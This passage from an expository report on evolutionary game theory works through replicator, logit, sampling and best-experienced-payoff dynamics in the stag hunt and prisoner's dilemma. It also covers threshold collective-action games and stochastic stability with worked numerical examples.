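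Once we know the curve, we can measure the basins. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) do this in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions* for a stag hunt with x* = 2/3. They treat x and y as the initial mixed strategies of two players and assume that every point in the square is equally likely. The players then reach mutual hare with probability (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 73.6%, and mutual stag with probability of about 26.4%. The curve has no area, so the probability of ending at the mixture is zero.

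In the running example with two villages, numerical integration gives a probability of about 64.5% of settling on hare and 35.5% on stag, compared with 60% and 40% in a single population. Hare is more likely with two villages because their shares of stag hunters are drawn independently and are seldom both high. Hare pays 3 and stag pays 5, so the average long-run payoff with two villages is about 3.7.

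Panageas and Piliouras use the same weighting to assess games whose equilibria differ greatly in quality. In one family of coordination games, the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best, but the average outcome from a random start stays within a factor of 1.21 of the best. They use a uniform starting distribution to avoid assuming anything about players' initial beliefs, but their method works with any other distribution. The choice of distribution matters a great deal in the stag hunt, because two villages are certain to reach all-stag if both start with a stag-hunting share above 0.6.

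## Do the results hold under other learning rules and in larger groups?

The replicator equation is one model of how a population responds to payoffs. People might also work out their best reply, make mistakes, try both actions for a while, or judge the population from a few encounters. With two actions, the earlier results hold under any rule that always moves people toward the action with the higher current payoff. They can fail when the action with the lower payoff can spread.

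### Rules that always favour the better-paid action

A learning rule is payoff monotone if the share of people using the better-paid action rises whenever both actions are in use. Under such a rule, the share x who cooperate rises when the advantage of cooperating, ax − b(1 − x), is positive and falls when it is negative. In a single population with two actions, x is the only variable, so the sign of the advantage determines where the population ends up. Under every payoff-monotone rule, a mixed population in the prisoner's dilemma moves to defection, and one in the stag hunt moves to all-hare if x starts below 0.6 and to all-stag if it starts above. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* credits the general result for coordination games to a 2011 paper by Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman.

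These rules differ in speed. Suppose each person reconsiders their action on average once per unit of time and switches to the current best reply. Then dx/dt is 1 − x when x is above 0.6 and −x when x is below it. A population that starts at 61% stag takes about 3.7 units of time to reach 99%, and one that starts at 60.1% takes only 0.02 units longer. Under the replicator equation the second population lingers near the mixture, but best repliers respond to a small payoff difference as strongly as to a large one. Best repliers can also adopt an action that nobody is using, so all-cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is not even a rest point for them.

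The speed of adjustment matters more when two populations play against each other. In the two-village example from the replicator model, if 80% of the first village and 38% of the second start out hunting stag, both villages end up hunting stag under the replicator equation. If the villagers use best replies instead, the first village's share falls to 60% when the second's has risen only to about 53%, and both end up hunting hare. Under either rule, each village always moves toward the action with the higher payoff. But the boundary between the basins depends on how fast the villages move relative to each other, which varies from rule to rule.

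The argument also depends on there being only two actions. When people compare their current action with just a few alternatives, a strictly dominated action can survive because it is often the second best. *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) traces this result to work by Ulrich Berger, Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm. With two actions, the second best is also the worst, so such comparisons don't help it survive.

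### Players who make more mistakes when less is at stake

Under the logit rule, people usually choose the better action but sometimes err, and they err more often when the two payoffs are close. If cooperating is ahead by D, a player who reconsiders chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−D/η))

where η measures noise in the same units as the payoffs. When η is close to zero, the player almost always picks the better action. When η is very large, she picks at random. The share of cooperators moves toward this probability, so it stops changing when the two are equal, which we can write as

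η ln[x/(1 − x)] = D

This rule isn't payoff monotone. If everyone hunts stag, some of those who reconsider will pick hare by mistake, so the share of stag hunters falls even though stag pays more.

In the prisoner's dilemma, D = −1 − x. The left side of the equation rises with x and the right side falls, so there is exactly one rest point. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, prove that this holds for every prisoner's dilemma at every noise level. At the rest point, a minority of people cooperate by mistake.

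In the stag hunt, D = 5x − 3, and the equation becomes

η ln[x/(1 − x)] = 5x − 3

The right side is a straight line. The left side is a curve that runs from minus infinity at x = 0 to plus infinity at x = 1. When η is small, they cross three times, close to 0, 0.6 and 1. The outer two rest points are stable and the middle one is unstable. As η grows, the upper two crossings approach each other, and they merge when the line just touches the curve. At that point the slopes are equal:

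η/[x(1 − x)] = 5, so η = 5x(1 − x)

Putting this value of η back into the equation gives

5x(1 − x) ln[x/(1 − x)] = 5x − 3

The only solution is x ≈ 0.824, which gives η ≈ 0.725. Above this noise level, the high-stag rest point no longer exists, and the population ends up mostly hunting hare wherever it starts.

| Noise η | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperators | Stag hunt: low rest point | Stag hunt: unstable rest point | Stag hunt: high rest point |
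|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7% | under 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.3% | 67% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 1.5% | 77% | 88% |
| 1 | 23% | 6.4% | none | none |

Even infrequent mistakes can destroy the high-stag state. At η = 0.725, a player who faces a population of stag hunters chooses hare only about 6% of the time, but each mistake lowers the payoff from hunting stag, which makes the next mistake more likely. The population can also fail to recover after the noise falls. If a stag-hunting population at η = 0.5 spends a long time at η = 1, its share of stag hunters falls toward 6%. When η returns to 0.5, that share is far below the 67% needed for recovery, so the population stays at hare.

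Risk dominance determines which state disappears. If a hare is worth 2 instead of 3, the margins swap and the low-stag rest point vanishes at η ≈ 0.725. If a hare is worth 2.5, neither equilibrium is risk dominant, and all three rest points merge at 50% when η reaches 1.25. *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) proves more generally that, in games of any size, strict equilibria are locally stable when noise is low and a single state attracts every population when noise is high.

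At any positive noise level, the logit rest points are not Nash equilibria of the original games. In the prisoner's dilemma at η = 0.5, for example, 10% of players cooperate, and each of them would gain by defecting. As the noise goes to zero, the rest points approach the Nash equilibria, including the stag hunt's unstable mixture.

### Players who try both actions and compare results

To choose a best reply, a player must know the payoffs and what other people are doing. In 1998, Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed a less demanding rule, in which a player tries each action k times, meeting a new partner each time, and then keeps the action with the higher total payoff. Economists call the resulting process best-experienced-payoff dynamics. As Sandholm and colleagues point out, the players don't need to know that they are in a game.

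This rule can make defection unstable. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Defecting against a cooperator gives 1 + g, and cooperating against a defector gives −l. When g = l = 1/2, the payoffs in the report's usual scale are (3, 0, 4, 1), which is the report's running example of the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5.

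With one trial of each action, cooperating comes out ahead only if the player meets a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting, for a comparison of 3 with 1. This happens with probability x(1 − x). People who reconsider adopt cooperation at that rate and abandon their old action at a rate of one, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − x = −x²

Cooperation dies out from every starting point, as Rajiv Sethi showed in 2000.

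With two trials of each action, the possible totals are as follows:

| Cooperators met in two trials | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |

Cooperating wins exactly when the player meets more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. She can meet one and none, which has probability 2x(1 − x) × (1 − x)², or two and fewer than two, which has probability x² × (1 − x²). The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

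dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)³ + x²(1 − x²) − x

When cooperators are rare, the right side is approximately 2x − x, which is positive. If 1% of the population cooperates, for example, a player has about a 2% chance of meeting a cooperator in her two cooperative trials. One such meeting gives her 3 in total, while defecting twice against defectors gives her 2, so she adopts cooperation. About 2% of those who reconsider then cooperate, compared with 1% of the population, and cooperation spreads. As cooperators become more common, a player who meets one while cooperating is more likely to have met one while defecting too, so cooperating wins less easily and eventually stops spreading. Setting the rate to zero and dividing by x gives

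1 − 5x + 6x² − 3x³ = 0

which has its only solution between 0 and 1 at x ≈ 0.282. Every population in which both actions are in use settles at about 28% cooperation.

A 28% share of cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because defecting pays more on average there, as it does at every other share. The rule sustains cooperation because the two sets of trials involve different partners, and a player who was lucky with her partners credits her own action.

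Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if g and l are both below 1/(k − 1), there is one globally stable state, with between 28% and 50% cooperation. The share rises with k, but so does the difficulty of meeting the condition. In the original payoffs, a single meeting with a cooperator is enough to make cooperation look better against a population of defectors if

R + (k − 1)S > kP

In the running prisoner's dilemma, this means 3 > k. With two trials, all-defect is unstable. With three, cooperating with one lucky meeting and defecting both total 3, so the outcome depends on how players break ties. If they toss a coin, half of the roughly 3x who have a lucky meeting adopt cooperation, which is still more than x, so cooperation spreads. If they always choose defection, it doesn't. With four trials, defecting totals 4 against 3 for cooperating, and all-defect is stable again. For any fixed payoffs,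 defection takes over from every mixed start once k is large enough.

The temptation payoff has little effect when k = 2. In the running example, where T is 5, the cooperation rate settles between about 24.5% and 28%, depending on how players break ties. Raising T further never lowers the rate below 24.5%, because a player who meets no cooperators while defecting never receives the temptation payoff. Arigapudi and colleagues note that their predicted rates are close to those in one-shot experiments.

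Trying both actions can also make an equilibrium unstable when it is stable under the replicator equation. In the running stag hunt with k = 2, hunting hare twice always gives 6, while hunting stag twice gives 10 if both partners hunt stag and 5 if only one does. Hare therefore has the higher total whenever at least one partner hunts hare. A player adopts stag with probability x², which is below x, so the population moves from any mixed start to all-hare. All-stag is therefore unstable, even though it is a strict equilibrium. Sandholm and colleagues call an action that destabilizes an equilibrium in this way a spoiler. With k = 3, stag gives 10 even if one of the three partners hunts hare, while hare gives 9, so all-stag is stable again.

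### Players who learn from samples of different sizes

Players may instead know the payoffs but have seen only a few other people's choices. Under sampling dynamics, a newcomer observes k people and chooses the best reply to that sample. This can't help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to any sample. In our stag hunt example, it leads to the same choices as trying each action k times, since a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. A hunter chooses stag if more than 60% of the people she sampled did.

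| People observed | Stag hunters she must see to choose stag | Where the population goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stays where it is |
| 2 | 2 | All-hare |
| 3 | 2 | All-stag from above 50%, all-hare from below |
| 4 | 3 | All-stag from above 77%, all-hare from below |
| Very many | Just over 60% | All-stag from above 60%, all-hare from below |

Changing the sample size moves the boundary and can remove it, but none of these populations settles at a mixture. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* proves that no mixture is stable in any two-action coordination game where all players have the same sample size, greater than one. The chance of seeing enough stag hunters equals their true share at no more than one point between 0 and 1. At that point, a small rise in the true share raises the chance by more than the rise itself, so the population moves further away.

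A mixture can be stable if some players have small samples and others have large ones. Let a share θ of newcomers observe two people, and let the rest observe so many that they know the true share of stag hunters. When x is above 0.6, everyone with a large sample hunts stag, and those with small samples hunt stag with probability x². The share of stag hunters then changes at the rate

dx/dt = θx² + (1 − θ) − x = (1 − x)(1 − θ − θx)

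This is zero at x = (1 − θ)/θ, positive just below that point and negative just above it, so the mixture there is stable. The point lies between 0.6 and 1 if θ is between 0.5 and 0.625. (The paper gives the range of θ as 0.5 to 0.6 for this game.) If θ is below 0.5, all-stag is stable. If θ is above 0.625, hare hunting spreads until the share of stag hunters falls below 0.6, and then the well-informed players give up stag too.

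For example, suppose 55% of newcomers observe only two people and choose hare if either of them hunts hare, while the rest are well informed. The population is stable when 82% hunt stag, made up of all the well-informed players and about 67% of the others. If the share of stag hunters rises to 90%, only 89.6% of newcomers choose stag, and the share falls back. If it drops to 75%, 75.9% of newcomers choose stag, and it recovers. The well-informed players support the share because stag is their best reply at all of these levels, while the others lower it by choosing hare whenever they see a hare hunter. A population that starts below 60% stag still moves to all-hare.

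When 82% of people hunt stag, the average payoff is 4.09 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare, so this mixture is not a Nash equilibrium. It is also far from the game's mixed equilibrium at 60%, which remains unstable. People with small samples lose by hunting hare, but the paper gives two reasons why they might not gather more information. Some markets have a steady supply of inexperienced people, such as first-time house buyers who deal with professional investors, and people tend to overestimate how well a small sample represents a population.

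Differences in noise between players have a similar effect under the logit rule. In the paper's coordination game, players get 2.5 for matching on one action, 1 for matching on the other and nothing for mismatching. If everyone has the same noise level η, a stable mixture in which each action has a share of at least 10% requires η = 1. At that level, 27% of players mistakenly choose the action with the higher matching payoff even when almost nobody else does. If 55% of players have η = 0.55 and the rest have η = 0.01, there is a stable mixture with 21% on that action, and only 8% of players would choose it when almost nobody else does. This mixture is also not a Nash equilibrium.

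### Changing what selection rewards

A population can also depart from the standard results because something other than the game affects growth. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, studies animals that compete for space or food mainly with others of their own type and also mate within their type. Each type's growth rate is its payoff in the game plus

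φ(x) = x(1 − x)/(x + m)

where x is the type's own share and m measures how hard it is to find a mate. The factor x/(x + m) is small for a rare type, which has trouble finding mates. The factor 1 − x is large for a rare type, which has little competition. With two types, the second effect is always stronger. Both types have the same numerator, x(1 − x), but the rarer one has the smaller denominator, so it grows faster. Cooperators gain φ(x) − φ(1 − x) from this, which is positive when they are below half the population and negative when they are above it.

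The size of the advantage matters. When m = 0.1, it never exceeds 0.376, while defecting is ahead by at least 1 in the running prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation still dies out. In the stag hunt, a stable mixture requires both margins to be below about 0.69, and they are 2 and 3. But if the payoffs of both games are a tenth as large, crowding outweighs the game over much of the range:

| Payoffs divided by ten, m = 0.1 | Stable shares of cooperators or stag hunters | Boundaries between their basins |
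|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% and 40% | 1.3% |
| Stag hunt | 0%, 44% and 100% | 5% and 97% |

The advantage vanishes when a type is extremely rare, because mates are too hard to find. All-defect and both pure equilibria of the stag hunt therefore remain stable, although their basins of attraction can be tiny. Kuperman proves that cooperators are always a minority in a stable prisoner's dilemma mixture.

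Neither mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Defecting still gives a higher payoff than cooperating when 40% cooperate, and hunting hare gives a higher payoff than hunting stag when 44% hunt stag. The growth rates are equal only after crowding is included. Kuperman does not regard this as an explanation of how cooperation evolves, since crowding helps whichever type is rare. The effect also requires the types to be fairly separate, which is more plausible for competing species or strains of bacteria than for two behaviours in one interbreeding population. When both types share the same resources and the population is below its maximum size, the effect reverses. A rare type then has few mates but gets no relief from competition, and a minority of cooperators can't persist in the prisoner's dilemma.

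*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* contains a more dramatic reversal, in which cooperation takes over the prisoner's dilemma completely. It does not contradict the result that selection eliminates strictly dominated actions, which still holds with the usual average payoffs. The reversal comes from replacing those averages with a logarithmic score. If the partner cooperates with probability y, cooperating scores R ln y + S ln(1 − y) and defecting scores T ln y + P ln(1 − y). The advantage of cooperating is then

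a ln y − b ln(1 − y)

In the running prisoner's dilemma this is −2 ln y − ln(1 − y). Both logarithms are negative when y is strictly between 0 and 1, so the expression is positive. Its minimum is about 1.91, at y = 2/3, and cooperation spreads from every mixed start.

The score comes from a model of how an agent might plan by Bayesian updating, in which evidence gradually shifts belief between hypotheses. The model treats each of the agent's actions as a hypothesis about the partner, and the action's payoffs as predicted counts of each of the partner's actions. High payoffs count against an action because they predict more events, and each additional event makes the prediction less likely to be exactly right. This penalty on high payoffs also eliminates cooperation in games where cooperating is dominant, so it doesn't favour cooperation in general.

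The score leaves out the number of different orders in which the predicted events could occur, and including it can also change the result. With that number included, the reversal still holds for the running payoffs. But adding 20 to every payoff first, which leaves both margins unchanged, gives the prisoner's dilemma four new rest points at which both players mix.

Under the logarithmic score, the stag hunt still has two basins of attraction, but the break-even probability drops from 0.6 to about 0.43, the solution of y² = (1 − y)³. More than half of all starting points then lead to stag, although hare is still risk dominant. The new break-even point is unstable and is not a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium either.

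The paper also describes earlier findings that dominated actions can survive because of random shocks to growth or biased imitation. A type whose growth fluctuates widely does worse in the long run than its average growth suggests, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. Lorens Imhof showed that cooperation takes over the prisoner's dilemma if the shocks to defectors have a sufficiently higher variance than those to cooperators. With the running payoffs, the difference must exceed 4. On imitation, Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Yannick Viossat found that a dominated action can stay in use if people prefer to copy rare behaviour. If they prefer to copy common behaviour, a dominated action can take over, provided that most people use it at the start and its disadvantage is small.

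### When three hunters must all cooperate

In groups of more than two, the value of cooperating depends on how many others cooperate, and the advantage is usually not a straight line in x, so it can change sign more than once. Under any payoff-monotone rule, x still rises when the advantage is positive and falls when it is negative, so we need only find where the sign changes.

Suppose three hunters must all take part to catch a stag. Each share is worth 5 and a hare is worth 3, as before. A hunter's two partners both hunt stag with probability x², so under replicator dynamics

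dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x² − 3)

The interior rest point is at x = √0.6, or about 0.775. It is a Nash equilibrium because stag and hare have equal payoffs there, but it is unstable, as in the two-person game. A population now reaches all-stag only if more than about 77.5% hunt stag at the start, up from 60%. If n hunters must all take part, the boundary is 0.6^(1/(n − 1)), which is about 94.5% for ten hunters.

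Small samples also destabilize all-stag more easily in larger groups. Suppose some newcomers observe the outcomes of two random three-person hunts, while the rest know the true success rate. If a small share ε of the population hunts hare, about 3ε of hunts fail, so a newcomer who observes two hunts sees at least one failure with probability of about 6ε. One failure in two hunts makes stag look worth 2.5, less than a hare, so that newcomer hunts hare. All-stag is therefore unstable if more than one-sixth of newcomers rely on two hunts, compared with one-half in the two-person game with two observed actions.

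### When two of three are enough

A stable mixture becomes possible when a group can succeed without everyone's help. Suppose three people can complete a project if at least two contribute. If the project succeeds, all three get a benefit of 3, including anyone who didn't help. Each contributor gives up 1, even if the project fails.

A person's contribution matters only if exactly one of the other two contributes. If neither does, the project fails anyway, and if both do, it succeeds anyway. The chance that exactly one does is 2x(1 − x), so the advantage of contributing is

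3 × 2x(1 − x) − 1 = 6x(1 − x) − 1

This is zero at x ≈ 0.21 and x ≈ 0.79, positive between them and negative outside. A population that starts below 21% moves to no contributions. One that starts above 21% moves to 79%, unless everyone contributes and there are no free riders to copy. The rest point at 0.21 is unstable and the one at 0.79 is stable.

Unlike the stable mixtures that came from sampling, trial periods or crowding, this one is a Nash equilibrium of the game itself. At 79%, contributing and free riding both have an expected payoff of about 1.87, and the project succeeds about 88% of the time. The game resembles the stag hunt when few people contribute, because contributing is worthwhile only if enough others do it, and Hawk–Dove when many contribute, because each person would rather leave the work to others. If the cost of contributing rises above 1.5, free riding does better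 at every x, because a contribution decides the outcome at most half the time, and the population always moves to no contributions.

Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, study a version in which extra contributors remain useful after the group reaches its threshold. The group multiplies its total contributions by a factor F and divides the result equally among all its members, but gets nothing if too few contribute. With three members, a threshold of two and a contribution of 1, a person's contribution raises her own share by 2F/3 if it brings the group to the threshold and by F/3 if both others have already contributed. The advantage of contributing is

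(F/3)(4x − 3x²) − 1

The expression in the second bracket peaks at 4/3, when x = 2/3, and equals 1 when everyone contributes. This gives three patterns:

| Multiplier F | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.25 | Defection takes over | F = 2: no interior rest points |
| Between 2.25 and 3 | Defection or a stable mixture | F = 2.5: unstable at 46%, stable at 88% |
| Above 3 | Defection or full contribution | F = 4: unstable at 23%, stable at 100% |

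The fixed-benefit project fits the middle row, and the two-person stag hunt fits the last row. The interior rest points are again Nash equilibria, whether stable or not, because both actions have the same payoff there. *Dying to cooperate* describes later work that adds further thresholds with larger rewards. In that work, cooperation rises to meet the next threshold if that is within reach and falls back otherwise.

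These patterns assume a large population. Pacheco and colleagues found that selection can run in the opposite direction when the population is about the size of a single group. Take three people who form the only group, with F = 4. If all contribute, each gets 3. If one stops, her payoff falls to 2.67, so she has no selfish reason to stop. But the two who still contribute get only 1.67. If they imitate whoever is doing best, they will copy her, and all three will end up with nothing.

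## Which equilibrium lasts when mistakes keep occurring?

An ESS can withstand one small invasion if selection has time to remove the mutants before more arrive. In a finite population where people keep making mistakes, enough of them will eventually err at once to push the population out of any equilibrium. So all-stag and all-hare are both temporary, and the population spends most of its time in whichever is harder to leave.

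In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob used this idea to select among equilibria. They looked for the states in which the population still spends a positive share of its time as the error rate goes to zero. These states are called stochastically stable, a concept Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990. For large populations and symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, the stochastically stable state is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

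### Counting the errors

Suppose each of 100 hunters hunts once with every other hunter in each period. They all see which action had the higher average payoff and intend to use it in the next period, but each mistakenly takes the other action with probability ε. If z of them hunt stag, a stag hunter averages 5(z − 1)/99, because she doesn't hunt with herself, and a hare hunter gets 3. Stag has the higher average payoff when z is at least 61.

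It therefore takes 61 simultaneous errors to leave all-hare and only 40 to leave all-stag. When ε is small, the chance of leaving in a given period is approximately the chance of exactly that many errors:

- from hare to stag: C(100, 61) × ε^61
- from stag to hare: C(100, 40) × ε^40

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k hunters err. Over a long stretch of time, moves from hare to stag and moves from stag to hare must be equally frequent, since they alternate. The share of time spent at each equilibrium, multiplied by the chance of leaving it, must therefore be the same for both. Dividing one chance by the other gives the long-run odds of finding the population at stag rather than hare:

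C(100, 61)/C(100, 40) × ε^21 ≈ 0.66 × ε^21

These odds go to zero as ε does, so only all-hare is stochastically stable. Yildiz derives in *Learning* that with N players the odds are roughly ε^((2x* − 1)N). The exponent is positive when x* is above 1/2, which is when hare is risk dominant. If a hare is worth 2 instead of 3, it takes 41 errors to leave hare and 60 to leave stag, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

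The payoff-dominant equilibrium is also selected when both actions have the same worst-case payoff. Suppose hares, too, can be caught only in pairs, so the payoffs are (5, 0, 0, 3). Then x* = 3/8, and the stag equilibrium has the higher payoff and takes more mistakes to leave.

Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different model. *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence* (Sandholm and Pauzner, 1997) compares the two models. In Young's, one representative for each role plays in each period and responds to an incomplete record of past play. If each representative in the stag hunt looks at 12 past choices, it takes 8 mistaken choices of stag to make stag the best reply in a hare-hunting society, but only 5 mistaken choices of hare to make hare the best reply in a stag-hunting one. The number of errors needed depends on how many past choices each representative looks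 at, not on the size of the population.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. If players choose best replies, they return to defection after any number of errors, so at any time a share ε of them cooperates by mistake. If they can only copy the better-paid action, a population of cooperators also stays there until someone errs, but a single error is enough to move it away, because a lone defector among 99 cooperators gets 5 while the cooperators average 2.97. To leave all-defect, all 100 players would have to err at once, since defectors do better as long as any remain. Continuing errors therefore strengthen the prediction of defection for any payoffs that make defection dominant.

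### How long does it take?

The average wait before leaving an equilibrium is one divided by the chance of leaving it in a given period. In the running stag hunt example, this wait grows like ε^(−40) for stag and ε^(−61) for hare as ε shrinks.

| Hunters | Error rate | Errors to leave stag | Average wait (periods) | Errors to leave hare | Average wait (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4 | 78 | 7 | 110,000 |
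| 10 | 1% | 4 | 500,000 | 7 | 860 billion |
| 100 | 10% | 40 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 61 | 6 × 10^34 |
| 100 | 1% | 40 | 1.3 × 10^52 | 61 | 1.6 × 10^94 |

If 100 hunters start out hunting stag, hunt once a day and make a mistake one day in ten, they can expect to keep hunting stag for about 900 billion years. The prediction that they will mostly hunt hare is correct in the limit, but it doesn't describe what they will do in their lifetimes. Ten hunters with the same error rate would switch to hare within a few months. According to Sandholm and Pauzner, Mailath and co-authors had suggested applying the model to small populations.

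Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish the "long run" from the "ultralong run". In the long run, a population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started. In the ultralong run, shocks have moved it between equilibria so often that its starting point no longer matters. Basins of attraction under replicator dynamics describe the long run, and stochastic stability describes the ultralong run. For a large population that meets at random, the starting point is usually a better guide to the equilibrium than stochastic stability is.

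If the population grows, the ultralong run may never arrive. With an error rate of 10%, the chance that at least 40% of N hunters err at once is roughly e^(−0.31N), and the chance that at least 60% do is roughly e^(−0.75N). Let the population grow very slowly, as c × ln t, where t is the number of periods so far, and let newcomers take up the prevailing action. The two chances become t^(−0.31c) and t^(−0.75c). An event whose chance falls like t^(−k) happens only finitely often if k is above 1, which gives three cases:

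- If c is below about 1.3, the population keeps leaving both equilibria.
- If c is between about 1.3 and 3.2, it can leave hare only finitely often but would always leave stag again, so it eventually hunts hare for good.
- If c is above about 3.2, it eventually stays at one equilibrium for good, and this can be either one.

At c = 3.3 the population has only about 46 members after a million periods, so almost any real growth is fast enough for the third case. Sandholm and Pauzner prove the general result and add that, as the error rate goes to zero, the population becomes almost certain to keep the first equilibrium it plays. They suggest applying the result to new technologies, where the few early adopters may determine what everyone uses later.

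### Hunters who meet only their neighbours

The waits are so long because 40% of the whole population has to err in the same period. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the risk-dominant equilibrium can take over within a reasonable time when people interact with only a few neighbours. In large populations that mix uniformly, history still largely determines play.

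To see why, suppose the 100 hunters stand in a ring and each hunts only with the two people beside her. A hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour in effect faces a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so she takes the risk-dominant action, hare. If everyone is hunting stag and two adjacent hunters err in the same period, each now has a hare-hunting neighbour and keeps hunting hare, and the hunters on either side of them switch too. The patch of hare hunters grows by two per period and covers the ring 49 periods later. With an error rate of 1%, some adjacent pair errs about once every 100 periods, compared with a wait of 1.3 × 10^52 periods under uniform mixing. A patch of stag hunters among hare hunters shrinks from both ends, so nearly everyone would have to err to bring stag back.

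If a hare is worth 2, stag is risk dominant, and patches of stag hunters spread instead. Two adjacent errors are enough to start this spread however large the ring is, and a larger ring has more places for them to occur. Sandholm and Pauzner therefore expect the risk-dominant equilibrium to survive population growth when people interact locally.

### What if some mistakes are rarer than others?

Error counting assumes that people err equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996) question this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If errors represent experiments, for example, people who already get the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while people stuck at the worse equilibrium may do so in the hope of leaving it.

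Their example has payoffs (8, 0, 4, 6), so x* is again 0.6. Suppose each of the 100 hunters errs with probability ε when hare is ahead but only ε^r when stag is ahead. The probability of leaving hare is still of order ε^61, but the probability of leaving stag is now of order ε^(40r). Stag is therefore harder to leave if 40r > 61, which means r > 1.525. In very large populations the threshold for r is 3/2. If r = 2 and hare hunters err 1% of the time, stag hunters err 0.01% of the time, and the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

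Bergin and Lipman prove that, with suitable error rates, play in the ultralong run can come arbitrarily close to any long-run outcome of the process without errors, including any division of time between stag and hare. They argue that which equilibrium is selected depends on an assumption about errors, and that this assumption therefore needs its own justification. They don't claim that the error rates that favour stag are the right ones.

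The reversal requires one error rate to go to zero faster than the other. If stag hunters always err a tenth as often as hare hunters, the odds of stag are multiplied by about 10^40, but they still go to zero as ε does. At a realistic error rate, a constant factor can matter a lot. The odds are about 200 to 1 in favour of hare when hare hunters err 1% of the time and stag hunters 0.1%, but about 7,000 to 1 in favour of stag when those rates are 2% and 0.2%.

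Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, asks which kinds of error preserve the original result. In his model one person at a time reconsiders, and the odds that she chooses stag over hare are e^(βg(D)). Here D is the payoff advantage of stag, g describes how strongly people respond to it, and β rises as noise shrinks. Multiplying the odds of each step from no stag hunters to N gives the long-run odds of all-stag against all-hare:

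e^(βN × average of g(D))

In the running example D = 5x − 3, so the average is over values of D spread evenly from −3 to 2. Suppose people are as likely to err when stag is ahead by some amount as when hare is ahead by the same amount. The values of g for D between −2 and 2 then cancel, leaving only those for D between −3 and −2, where hare is ahead. Hare is therefore selected under any noise with this symmetry, including constant error rates and the logit rule. Under the logit rule, the average is (a − b)/2, or −0.5.

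Blume shows that without the symmetry, there is always some coordination game in which the other equilibrium is selected. In the running example, if hunters respond three times as strongly to a payoff difference when stag has the higher payoff, the average rises from −0.5 to 0.3 and stag is selected.

The disagreement is therefore about what makes people careful. A hunter who errs loses 3 when everyone hunts hare and 2 when everyone hunts stag. If people take more care when they would lose more by a mistake, they err less at hare, which makes hare more likely to last. If they experiment less when they are doing well, they err less at stag, where they get 5 instead of 3. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) describes a 1998 model by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull in which avoiding errors takes effort, and people err less at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The article argues that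 this result comes from the assumption that people focus on what they would lose by a mistake, not from the effort of avoiding one.

Local interaction makes the form of the errors less important. In the ring, leaving stag takes two errors and leaving hare takes about N. Even if stag hunters err with probability ε^r, hare is still selected once N is well above 2r. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove more generally, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, that for any given pattern of error rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in local interaction games once the population is large enough.

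### When a lucky pair can convert everyone

So far each hunter's payoff has been an average over many partners. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) instead pair players at random and let them switch to whichever action earned more on average in those matches. As errors become rare, their model selects the efficient equilibrium even when the other one is risk dominant.

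Miękisz sketches the reason in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*. Suppose the 100 hunters form 50 random pairs in each period, and everyone then copies the action with the higher average payoff. If two hare hunters hunt stag by mistake and are paired with each other, they get 5 each while everyone else gets 3, so everyone switches to stag. Leaving stag takes at least 29 mistakes. With fewer, the average payoff from stag stays above 3 even if every hare hunter is paired with a stag hunter, who then gets nothing.

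With a 1% error rate, a hare-hunting population switches to stag after about 270 periods on average, while a stag-hunting population lasts more than 10^33 periods. The model therefore selects the better equilibrium and avoids long waits. But it requires 98 people to change what they do because one pair succeeded.

Miękisz shows that the outcome can change if only one hunter at a time can switch. When two stag hunters happen to be paired, only one person can copy them before everyone is randomly paired again. In a large population, average payoffs are then usually close to their expected values, so hunting stag usually does worse than hunting hare when fewer than 60% hunt stag. For any low, fixed error rate, a large enough population spends almost all its time with most people hunting hare. The model selects stag if the error rate is taken to zero before the population is made large, but hare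 if the population is made large first, so the prediction for a real population depends on both its size and its error rate.

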